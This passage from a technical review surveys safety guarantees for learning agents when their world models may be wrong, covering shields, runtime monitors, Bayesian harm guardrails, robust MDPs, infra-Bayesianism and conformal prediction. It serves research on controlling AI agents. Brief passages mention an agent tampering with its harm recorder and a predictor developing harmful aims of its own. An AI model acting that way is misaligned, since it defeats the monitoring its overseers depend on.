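A changing environment causes a similar problem. Driving on dry road may rule out the candidate model for ice, which will then be missing when the car reaches a frozen bridge. Fulton and Platzer partly address this by restoring the full set of candidates whenever the system finishes one task and begins another. They tried this on a simulated car that first crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian, who may or may not step into the road. The guarantee carries over only if every state in which the first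 task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

### Experiments that narrow the choice

The basic algorithm discards a candidate only when the outcome of an action happens to contradict it. Fulton and Platzer's active version looks for safe actions on which the candidates' predictions differ. The car could briefly test its brakes 200 metres from the obstacle, learn which candidate is right, and then keep the shorter distance if the road allows it.

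They prove that the probability of a wrong candidate remaining in the set tends to zero if four conditions hold. The set of actions must be finite, and one candidate must be accurate. Every state must have an action that is safe under all the candidates and would expose the wrong one. The algorithm must have a fixed positive chance of taking such an action whenever one is available. If these conditions hold for every wrong candidate, then with probability one only the accurate model eventually remains.

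"In every state" is a strong condition that a stationary car doesn't meet, because pressing the brakes at a standstill reveals nothing about them. Fulton and Platzer also give a small example in which discarding a candidate whenever possible is not enough. A controller acts only once, setting x to 0 or 1, and x then changes at a rate F. The candidates are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. If F is really 0 and the controller sets x to 0, the next observation refutes F = 5 but not F = x, which also predicts that x will stay at 0. The controller can't act again, so it never rules out F = x, although setting x to 1 would have refuted both wrong candidates.

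Safety doesn't depend on convergence. If two candidates remain indistinguishable forever, the system continues to obey both and may be slower than necessary.

Fulton and Platzer compared the 2019 algorithm with justified speculative control on the cruise-control problem. They multiplied the car's relative acceleration by an unknown factor p, so that the same command had a stronger or weaker effect. The simulator drew p once per episode. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each. They built the candidate models by using one update to insert p into the equations and another to give it particular values.

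Model update learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and earned a much higher total reward. These results support the theorem, but the comparison favours the newer method because Fulton and Platzer designed the experiments for a set of candidates that contains the true model. The 2018 method had only one model, without the factor. Fulton and Platzer also simplified the continuous models into discrete steps and translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the program that ran was not verified.

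### When every candidate is wrong

Now suppose the car is on ice, where its brakes slow it by only 3 m/s each second. Neither candidate is right.

| Deceleration | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Speed after one second of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (candidate) | 25 m | 12 m/s |
| 5 m/s² (candidate) | 40 m | 15 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (actual) | 67 m | 17 m/s |

The car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, which is safe under both candidates. After a second it is still moving at 17 m/s, so the model monitors reject both candidates. It then has 21.5 metres left but needs 48 to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as possible the whole way, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·3·40), or about 12.6 m/s.

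The published algorithm may not even continue braking. Its listing computes the available actions as

    avail = {a ∈ A : ∀ m ∈ M, m.safe(s_curr, a)}

where A is the set of all actions and s_curr is the current state. Once M is empty, the condition "for all m in M" is true of every action, because no candidate is left to reject any. The set avail therefore equals A, and the learner may press the accelerator. The software becomes least restrictive at the moment when it has the most evidence that it doesn't understand the road.

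This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, since an accurate candidate would have kept M from becoming empty. Fulton and Platzer discuss the case in *Safe AI for CPS*. They suggest looking for any model, verified or not, that might still give reasonable behaviour, but say a system should use an unverified model only as a last resort. The listing doesn't include this search.

A deployed version must test whether M is empty before it computes the available actions. If M is empty, the software should raise an alarm and take control away from the learner. For the car, the obvious fallback is full braking. This doesn't restore the guarantee, because the proofs for all the candidates rest on premises that have turned out to be false, but it makes a crash less severe. If the car had tested its brakes 200 metres away and found both candidates wrong there, full braking would also prevent the crash.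 The software must also test for the case where candidates remain but no action is safe under all of them.

These cases would not be rare. If the actual deceleration were 5.1 m/s², an exact monitor would reject both candidates although the car was in no danger. Each candidate therefore has to cover a range of values. An engineer could add a candidate that assumes only that the brakes provide at least 2 m/s². Braking on ice would not refute it, and the car would stop in time because it would keep 100 metres from the obstacle. But braking on a dry road would not refute it either, so the car would have to keep 100 metres in all conditions. To drive normally, the car needs a way to narrow the range as it collects data on its braking.

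### One proof for a whole range of models

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with a single model that contains unknown quantities. A shield, like VeriPhy's sandbox, replaces an untrusted agent's unsafe actions with a fallback. This one is adaptive because its limits depend on bounds on the unknowns, which measurements tighten during operation. The prover treats the unknowns as symbols, so one proof covers every value within the bounds.

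One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The driver, who may be a learning program, commands an acceleration u between −B and A. The actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ describes how strongly the train responds and φ is a constant push, such as the effect of a slope. Neither is known, but the shield has a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_high. Full braking therefore slows the train by at least θ_low·B − φ_high. With x for the train's position and v for its speed, the invariant is that this is enough to stop in time:

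    θ_low·B − φ_high > 0  ∧  x + v²/(2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e

Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking is then 0.7 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs about 286 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the stopping distance falls to about 235 metres.

Feng and colleagues' software turns such a description into formulas that someone must prove before the shield can run. These include the usual conditions on the invariant and one that guarantees the controller a permitted action. Another requires that tighter bounds never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one. Without it, a train could be safe under its old bounds but too close to stop under the new ones.

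The unknown can also be a function. In another version, the track's slope varies from place to place, and its effect on the train changes by at most k per metre. Measuring the slope at one point therefore bounds its effect at nearby points, and this bound loosens by k for each metre the train travels. Far from any measurement, the shield uses a worst-case bound for the whole track.

### Learning the bounds from noisy measurements

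A noisy measurement can give a bound that is very likely, but not certain, to hold. Suppose the car's true deceleration is a constant 5 m/s² and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the tolerated probability of a false bound is one in a million, the bound must be about 4.75 standard deviations, or 2.4 m/s², below the reading. A single reading of 5 m/s² therefore gives a lower bound of only about 2.6 m/s², and the car must keep 76 metres away.

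Averaging 25 independent readings divides the random error by five. If they average 5, the guaranteed deceleration is about 4.5 and the distance falls to 44 metres. The general formula for n readings with standard deviation σ is

    lower bound = average − z·σ/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen probability, here 4.75.

Each new bound may be false, so Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers will accept. Every statistical estimate uses up part of this budget. When too little is left for another estimate, the shield continues to enforce the bounds it already has.

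The agent can choose how to use the budget and which measurements to average, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. If the car could look at 25 readings and keep only the highest, it would overestimate how well its brakes work. The shield also forbids using the same measurement in more than one control cycle. The agent's next action may depend on earlier readings, so reusing them would indirectly allow the same kind of selection.

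The main theorem guarantees that the system stays safe throughout a run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget, if two conditions hold. The starting state must satisfy the invariant and the initial bounds, and the real environment must be what Feng and colleagues call compatible. An environment is compatible if the model allows everything it does for some fixed values of the unknowns, and if the measurement errors are independent and follow the stated distribution.

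This is still a form of realizability, although a much weaker one than assuming that the true deceleration is one of two listed values. It fails if the track is steeper than the worst-case bound, or if the brakes wear out during a run in which the model treats them as constant. It also fails if a sensor has a constant error, which averaging can't remove. If every reading of the car's deceleration were 1 m/s² too high, an average of 25 readings would be about 6 m/s², and the shield would set the distance at 36 metres although the car needs 40.

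The published algorithm has a controller monitor and a fallback, but no model monitor, so it doesn't check whether the physics still follows the model. A monitor that checks whether any values of the unknowns could explain the latest readings would catch some violations. It would miss the faulty sensor, because a deceleration of 6 m/s² would explain those readings perfectly.

### Results of the adaptive shield

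Feng and colleagues tested the shield in simulation on four tasks. In the first, a train repeatedly carries goods over the same hill. In the second, a train faces a different track in each episode. In the third, a robot must find a bridge across a river at night, using a lamp that lights only its immediate surroundings. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid an intruder.

The experiments compared three learners: one without a shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one whose shield kept its initial bounds, much as in justified speculative control. Returns are average rewards after training and are comparable only within a row. All figures are averages over three training runs.

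| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, smoother tracks, high sensor noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot and bridge | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

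Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost. The robot succeeded at its task only with adaptive bounds, learning to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, it never learned where it was safe to cross.

The absence of crashes can't confirm the stated probabilities, which depend on the theorem and its premises. In all but the first task, the crash budget was one in ten million per episode. Training lasted thousands of episodes, so there would probably have been no crash even if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

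The aircraft task addresses a weakness in the earlier verification of ACAS X, which assumed that the intruder never manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues' shield allows for two kinds of intruder. One follows the same collision avoidance rules as the aircraft and tries to keep clear, and the other may take the worst possible action. The aircraft treats every intruder as hostile until its movements show that it is following the rules, and only then uses a gentler manoeuvre. Starting from the pessimistic assumption makes the premise easier to satisfy. However, an intruder that followed the rules at first and then stopped would fit neither description.

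The extra computation and proof effort seem acceptable for systems of this size. Shielding took less than 15 per cent of training time, even in unoptimised Python. The four tasks produced 32 formulas to prove, of which 27 needed little or no human help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user of KeYmaera X can prove each of the others in under an hour. It is harder to choose a family of models broad enough to contain the real system and narrow enough to permit useful actions.

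### Learned models and early warnings

Some designers learn the family of models from data instead of writing it down. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses function encoders, a machine-learning method that represents each possible environment as a mixture of learned functions. During operation, the shield infers which mixture fits and uses conformal prediction to filter out actions whose effects are too uncertain. It reduced safety violations in simulated tasks that differed from the training data. Engineers don't have to specify the equations, but the method needs a set of recorded data before it can start, and its guarantee is weaker. The theory bounds the average rate at which the agent incurs safety costs, not the probability that the agent ever causes harm, and it relies on assumptions about how those costs arise.

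Another approach is to detect a mismatch between the model and reality before the system gets close to danger. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) proposes replacing a monitor's yes-or-no answer with a number that measures how far an action is from violating the safety conditions. Engineers could record these margins while a controller trains in simulation and compare them with the margins in real use. Suppose a car usually had 30 metres to spare when it began to brake in training, but has only 10 on a real road. It may not have violated a safety condition yet, but the difference suggests that the simulation left something out. Mitsch presents this as an open challenge, so there is no theorem yet for how large a difference should count as a warning.

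## Probability bounds when no candidate model may be true

An AI agent that runs errands on the internet could have thousands of candidate models, and almost any action would cause harm under at least one of them. If the agent had to stay safe under all of them, it could do very little. A weaker guarantee is that the probability of harm, taking into account how plausible each candidate is, is at most some number p.

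A bound on the probability of harm can mislead if it applies only to single actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of harm, has about a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The bound also depends on the model used to calculate it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm under the true model that doesn't require knowing which candidate is true. The bound is for a guardrail, which is software that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk looks too high. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may overrule that member. Relying on whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one.

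### Weighing the candidates by evidence

Designers start by giving each candidate a prior, its probability before any data. Bayes' rule then turns the priors into posteriors, the probabilities after the data:

    posterior of i = (prior of i × probability of the data under i) / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all candidates, so the posteriors always add up to 1. Suppose that three candidates remain and the agent proposes an action:

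| Candidate | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to 0.0144, the average probability of harm. This is a reasonable estimate but not an upper bound, because if B is true the actual risk is 0.05. The highest figure in the table, 0.9, is an upper bound if one of the three candidates is true, but a guardrail that used it would block the action because of one with a posterior probability of 1 per cent.

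Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations that all come from the same distribution. If the true model is among the candidates, has a prior above zero and differs from all the others, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it has the highest posterior. Another candidate can then have a larger product in the last column only if it predicts more harm than the true model does. The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the one predicted by the candidate with the largest product.

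In the table, C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.9. The theorem also doesn't give the number of observations needed, and independence is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

### Why a few candidates are enough

The second result allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's actions. It relies on the fact that the true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far. If the data really come from the true model, the quantity 1/posterior does not increase on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy now, sell at that price and make money on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

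    posterior of the true model ≥ δ × its prior, at all times

Suppose that A, B and C each had a prior of one third, and that δ is 0.05. The true model's posterior then has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below about 0.017. C's posterior has fallen to 0.01, so the guardrail can ignore C, and the bound becomes 0.05, the higher of the figures for A and B.

The published theorem uses a slightly different cut-off. It ranks the candidates by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. B's fraction is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and C's is 0.01. Any α above 0.01 and up to 0.091 therefore keeps only A and B. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is always among those kept, and

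    true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among those kept

The guardrail keeps only finitely many candidates, even if it starts with infinitely many, because each additional one must increase the combined posterior of those kept by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and that total can't exceed 1.

The bound depends heavily on how certain the designers want to be. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below about 0.0033. C then stays in, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Long lists of candidates have a similar effect. With a thousand equally likely candidates and 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00005. Since nobody knows which model is true, the designers don't know its prior and need a lower limit for it.

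Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate models, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The true model was always among the 1,024, so the results show how much reward is lost to caution but not how the guardrail performs when no candidate model is true.

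Keeping several candidates can also protect against a faulty record of harm. One candidate might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. They make the same predictions while the recorder works, so data from that period can't show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the candidate that predicts actual harm classifies tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

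### When the truth is a fourth model

Suppose the true model is D, which nobody listed, and that under D the action causes harm with probability 0.99. The average (0.0144), the figure for the two leading candidates (0.05) and the overall maximum (0.9) are all too low. If the probability of harm under D were 0.03, the 0.05 would be high enough, but only by luck. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, because D's prior is zero and no positive α can be less than δ times zero.

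This cannot be detected from the posteriors. Even if the data were a million times more probable under D than under A, the table would be the same, because Bayes' rule compares the listed candidates only with one another. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, by contrast, discards refuted models, so it can run out of candidates and thereby show that all of them were wrong. A separate test of how well A fits the data might reveal the problem, but not if A is wrong only about actions that nobody has tried.

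More data may make things worse. When the observations are independent and the true model is missing, the posterior concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as Bengio and colleagues and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) both explain. KL divergence measures how much worse a candidate predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution would. The closest candidate by this measure can still be badly wrong about harm.

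For example, suppose an agent has made 200 routine payments, of which the bank rejected 20, and has two candidate models, neither entirely right. Candidate E predicts that the bank rejects 10 per cent of payments, and candidate F predicts 20 per cent. The agent now considers paying from a new account, which it has never done. The true probability that this causes harm is 0.95, as F predicts, but E predicts 0.001. If the two started with equal priors, E is now about 1,500 times as probable as F, because it predicts routine payments better. The guardrail therefore drops F at 95 per cent confidence and reports a bound of 0.001, far below the true probability of harm.

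If the observations are not independent, the posterior may never settle on a useful answer. For example, a forecaster might assume that a sequence comes from tossing a biased coin when it actually consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the forecaster puts the chance of another result of the same kind at about two-thirds, but the next run is of the opposite kind and twice as long.

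A posterior can still be useful when no candidate is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes it as the solution to an optimisation problem, which is still meaningful to anyone who accepts the problem's measure of a good belief. A's 0.90 is then the weight A receives in that solution rather than the probability that A is true. The review also covers modified versions of the problem that behave better under misspecification.

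In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a system trained only to predict, with no reward for the consequences of its predictions. They prove, under assumptions about training, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous even with a guardrail. But they calculate danger from the Bayesian posterior, not the true distribution, and acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. The theorem therefore covers a predictor that develops harmful aims of its own, but not harm from honest mistakes.

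Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the final safety probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The calculation is sound, but it needs a value of ε obtained from outside the model.

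Another option is to surround each candidate with similar distributions. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses the worst distribution within a chosen KL divergence ε of each candidate, so that a decision maker does not underestimate the quantity of interest in the long run. An ε of 0.01 raises a predicted harm probability of 0.001 to about 0.008, and an ε of 0.1 raises it to about 0.037. This protects against small errors. Covering the new bank account would require an ε of about 6.4, and the guardrail would then have to use a risk of 0.95 for every action to which E assigns a harm probability of 0.001.

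### The worst case over transition probabilities

A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed transition probabilities determine which state comes next. A robust Markov decision process replaces each list of probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every list the designers consider possible. The agent chooses the policy with the best average result under the least favourable probabilities in the set. If the real probabilities are in the set, the policy will do at least that well on average. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls this guaranteed average the highest worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these models and their use in formal verification.

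The calculation works backwards from the last step, using a method that *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it separately in 2005. Adapted from reward to harm, it becomes

    risk(s, n) = min over a, max over p in U(s, a), of Σ p(s′) · risk(s′, n − 1)

Here risk(s, n) is the worst-case probability of harm within n steps from state s, and U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk is 1 in a harmful state, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain.

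Suppose that a pump's seal can wear out and then burst. The probabilities depend on the weather:

| Weather | Seal wears out in a day | Worn seal bursts in a day | Wear on day one, burst on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Hot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

If the weather stays the same, the risk over two days is at most 0.03. The calculation above gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 because it chooses the worst probability separately for each state. That figure is correct if a cold day can precede a hot one. Otherwise, it is twice the real maximum.

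*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that these separate worst cases can be very conservative. Allowing arbitrary connections between states makes the problem intractable, so the paper proposes a restricted kind, in which a few common factors drive all the transitions. It shows how to compute the best policy efficiently under this restriction.

Designers often build the uncertainty set around observed frequencies. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a larger set is more likely to contain the truth but gives a weaker guarantee. If the set contains every distribution within KL divergence r of the observed frequencies, the probability that the real result is worse than guaranteed shrinks roughly as exp(−n·r) for a large number n of observations. With 500 observations and r = 0.01, that is a little under 1 per cent. The observations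 must come from the environment where the agent will act.

As in the tank model, wide enough ranges can make up for a missing variable, such as water pressure. But the pump model must include every kind of harm that matters. If the inlet pipe can also burst and the model has no state for a burst pipe, the calculated risk leaves out that harm.

### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe the whole world, even approximately. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no list of complete models that the agent can handle will include the true one.

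In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a belief Ψ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The expected reward under such a belief is the lowest expected reward that any member gives:

    E_Ψ[reward] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[reward]

A set with only one member is an ordinary probability distribution. A set that contains every distribution represents complete ignorance.

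AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, gives an example of a belief that covers only part of the world. An agent sees one bit a day and has a hypothesis about the bits on even days but none about those on odd days. In this example, the even bits are 1 with probability 0.9, and somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 1.10 dollars if the next bit is 1 and costs a dollar if it is 0. On an even day the expected gain is 89 cents, so the agent accepts. On an odd day the worst-case result is a loss of a dollar, so it declines.

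The agent could instead average over the possibilities and treat an odd bit as a fair coin toss. The bet would then seem worth 5 cents. But somebody who knew the odd bits in advance could offer the bet only when the next odd bit was 0, and the agent would lose every time. Kosoy adds that it is unclear what averaging would mean when the space of possibilities is infinite-dimensional.

Appel and Kosoy define a model M as a rule that assigns a set of distributions M(a) to each action a. The environment is consistent with M if its response to a always follows some distribution in M(a), whatever has happened before. That distribution may change each time and may depend on the agent's earlier behaviour. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects around it fairly well, while the model represents each person's behaviour as a set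 of possibilities.

Each model only gives limits on what can happen, so several models can be true at once. Realizability therefore becomes a much weaker premise, because it requires only that at least one model on the list gives limits that hold in the world. The guarantee is useful only if those limits are also tight enough to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

The guarantee concerns regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of what a true model promises over T rounds:

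    regret = T × (best worst-case reward under M) − (expected total reward)

Appel and Kosoy take the largest value of this total shortfall over all environments consistent with M. For tasks with finitely many states, they prove a bound that grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. The shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, so in the long run the agent does at least about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve a comparable bound.

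A regret bound is a weak protection against catastrophe because it allows for mistakes while the agent learns. Suppose each round earns a reward of 1 if it is harmless and 0 otherwise, and a true model implies that some action is safe with probability at least 0.999. Over 10,000 rounds, that action would cause harm in at most 10 rounds on average. An agent with a regret of √T, where T is the number of rounds, could cause harm in 100 more, or 110 in total. That might be acceptable if the harm is a rejected payment, but not if it is an explosion.

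The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation, which is preliminary, and tests it on very small problems. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, which pay out with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better lever has some chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a prior, which may be badly wrong, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst without assigning a probability to the world being risky.

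| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing a good prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher. However, the experiment doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing from the candidates, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian agent gave the risky world a prior of 1 per cent.

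Aryal and colleagues also tried a game in which one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first lever paid out more often for a thousand rounds. This is the right policy if an opponent controls the levers, but otherwise it can miss higher payouts from the first lever.

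### Candidates that may abstain

In standard Bayesian inference, every candidate must predict every observation, so a weather model would also have to predict elections. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial explanations as an open problem. *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, an undated poster by Burgess and Cohen on work in progress, proposes candidates that can abstain, so a weather model would make predictions only about weather. Burgess and Cohen report a proof that if one partial model is accurate, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model makes predictions. They also state a harm bound for those times, but had not yet proved that it becomes tight as data accumulate. When the accurate model abstains, these results give no assurance about harm.

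*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers candidate models that assign outcomes probabilities adding up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as complete ignorance, so each candidate represents a set of distributions. For example, if a candidate assigns 0.6 to safety and 0.1 to harm, the remaining 0.3 could belong to either, and the probability of harm lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A cautious guardrail would use 0.4.

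Researchers disagree about how much partial models can achieve. In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argued that being conservative about an incomplete model gains little, because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world. For example, if a model can't tell safe code from code with an unknown security flaw, a guardrail that assumes the worst will never let any code run. A defender of the proposal replied that people can be almost certain of partial facts even when every complete description is improbable. Any particular floor plan for a randomly chosen building may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. This reply is convincing for specifications that depend only on such facts, but it doesn't answer the critic's example, where safety depends on the details that a partial model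 would leave out.

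## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of observations

Every bound in the previous section depends on a correct description of at least part of the world. Statistics and machine learning also offer guarantees that need no such description. They hold for every possible sequence of observations, including one that an opponent chose to make the method fail. But they concern long-run averages, which can be good even when the system causes a disaster.

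### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Hsu and Tsukamoto use to bound a model's error, can also put an interval around each new prediction. Suppose a program forecasts a tank's water level one hour ahead, and the 90th smallest of its 99 recorded errors is 0.3 litres. An interval extending 0.3 litres on either side of the next forecast then has a 90 per cent chance of containing the actual level.

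The method works for any forecasting program, because a bad one has larger errors and so gets a wider interval. But it needs past and future cases to be exchangeable, and they aren't if the recorded errors come from dry weather and the next forecast is for a storm. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 survey, applies the basic coverage guarantee to controllers and runtime monitors under the same assumption.

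Even with exchangeability, the 90 per cent coverage is an average over all conditions. If storms make up a tenth of all hours, the intervals could contain the actual level in every dry hour and in no stormy one. No method can fully fix this without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers conditions that vary so finely that no exact case recurs. A method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage in each case, whatever the distribution, must then produce intervals of infinite expected length, even if the actual distribution is simple.

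### Correcting the intervals as errors occur

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the premise of exchangeability by adjusting the intervals after each forecast. At step t, their method builds an interval that would miss a fraction αₜ of the time if the past were a reliable guide. It then observes the result and updates αₜ:

    αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

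Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.001 and narrows the next interval.

The proof depends on the fact that αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method produces an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. After T steps, αₜ has moved from its starting value by exactly γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Since the total movement is limited, so is this difference:

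    |miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

If αₜ also starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T, so the gap is at most about 0.09 after 1,000 steps and 0.009 after 10,000. The proof requires no assumption about how the observations arise.

A larger step size lets the method react faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a target coverage of 90 per cent to forecast share price volatility. Intervals without the correction failed to cover the volatility of shares in the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the correction, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target.

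### Regret bounds

Online learning offers a similar guarantee for choices. In each round, a program picks one of K options while an opponent, who doesn't know which one it will pick, assigns each option a loss between 0 and 1. The program then sees all the losses. It can do almost as well as the single option that was best in hindsight, but it can't guarantee a low total loss, because the opponent can make every option bad. Its regret is its expected total loss minus the best option's total loss.

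A standard algorithm called Hedge starts by giving each option the same weight, and it picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by e^(−η·loss), where η sets how fast it learns. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that the best choice of η for T rounds gives

    regret ≤ √(2T ln K)

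With ten options, the regret is at most about 68 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.068 per round, and about 215 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.021 per round. As with adaptive conformal inference, the average gap shrinks towards zero on every sequence.

Low regret and coverage are separate guarantees. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret doesn't guarantee useful coverage when an opponent chooses the sequence. The update rule of Gibbs and Candès is an online learning algorithm with a regret bound, but its coverage proof relies on a separate fact, that αₜ stays within limits.

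### Why good averages can be unsafe

Misses can cluster even when the average miss rate is guaranteed. Suppose 900 forecasts in a row are so accurate that none misses. In the example above, αₜ then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the intervals shrink to almost nothing. If a storm now makes each error larger than any before it, the next 112 forecasts can all miss. The overall miss rate is about 11 per cent, close to the target, but a controller that relied on the intervals would have used wrong ones throughout the storm. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

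A method can also meet its target without providing any information. It could produce an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, which gives a miss rate of 10 per cent on any sequence. Ramalingam and colleagues study a stricter standard that rules this out by requiring the miss rate to be right separately for each setting of the interval's threshold. This standard still concerns averages. They prove that, under mild conditions, it is equivalent to a stronger kind of regret bound.

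Adaptive conformal inference is more informative than that, but its proof relies on infinite intervals, and in practice it can produce too many. In one simulation in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), a step size of 0.05 produced 562 infinite intervals. A step size of 0.01 gave a finite interval that missed the true value in only 53 of those cases, so most of the infinite intervals seem to have been unnecessary. An infinite interval for the tank's level gives the controller no basis for choosing one flow over another.

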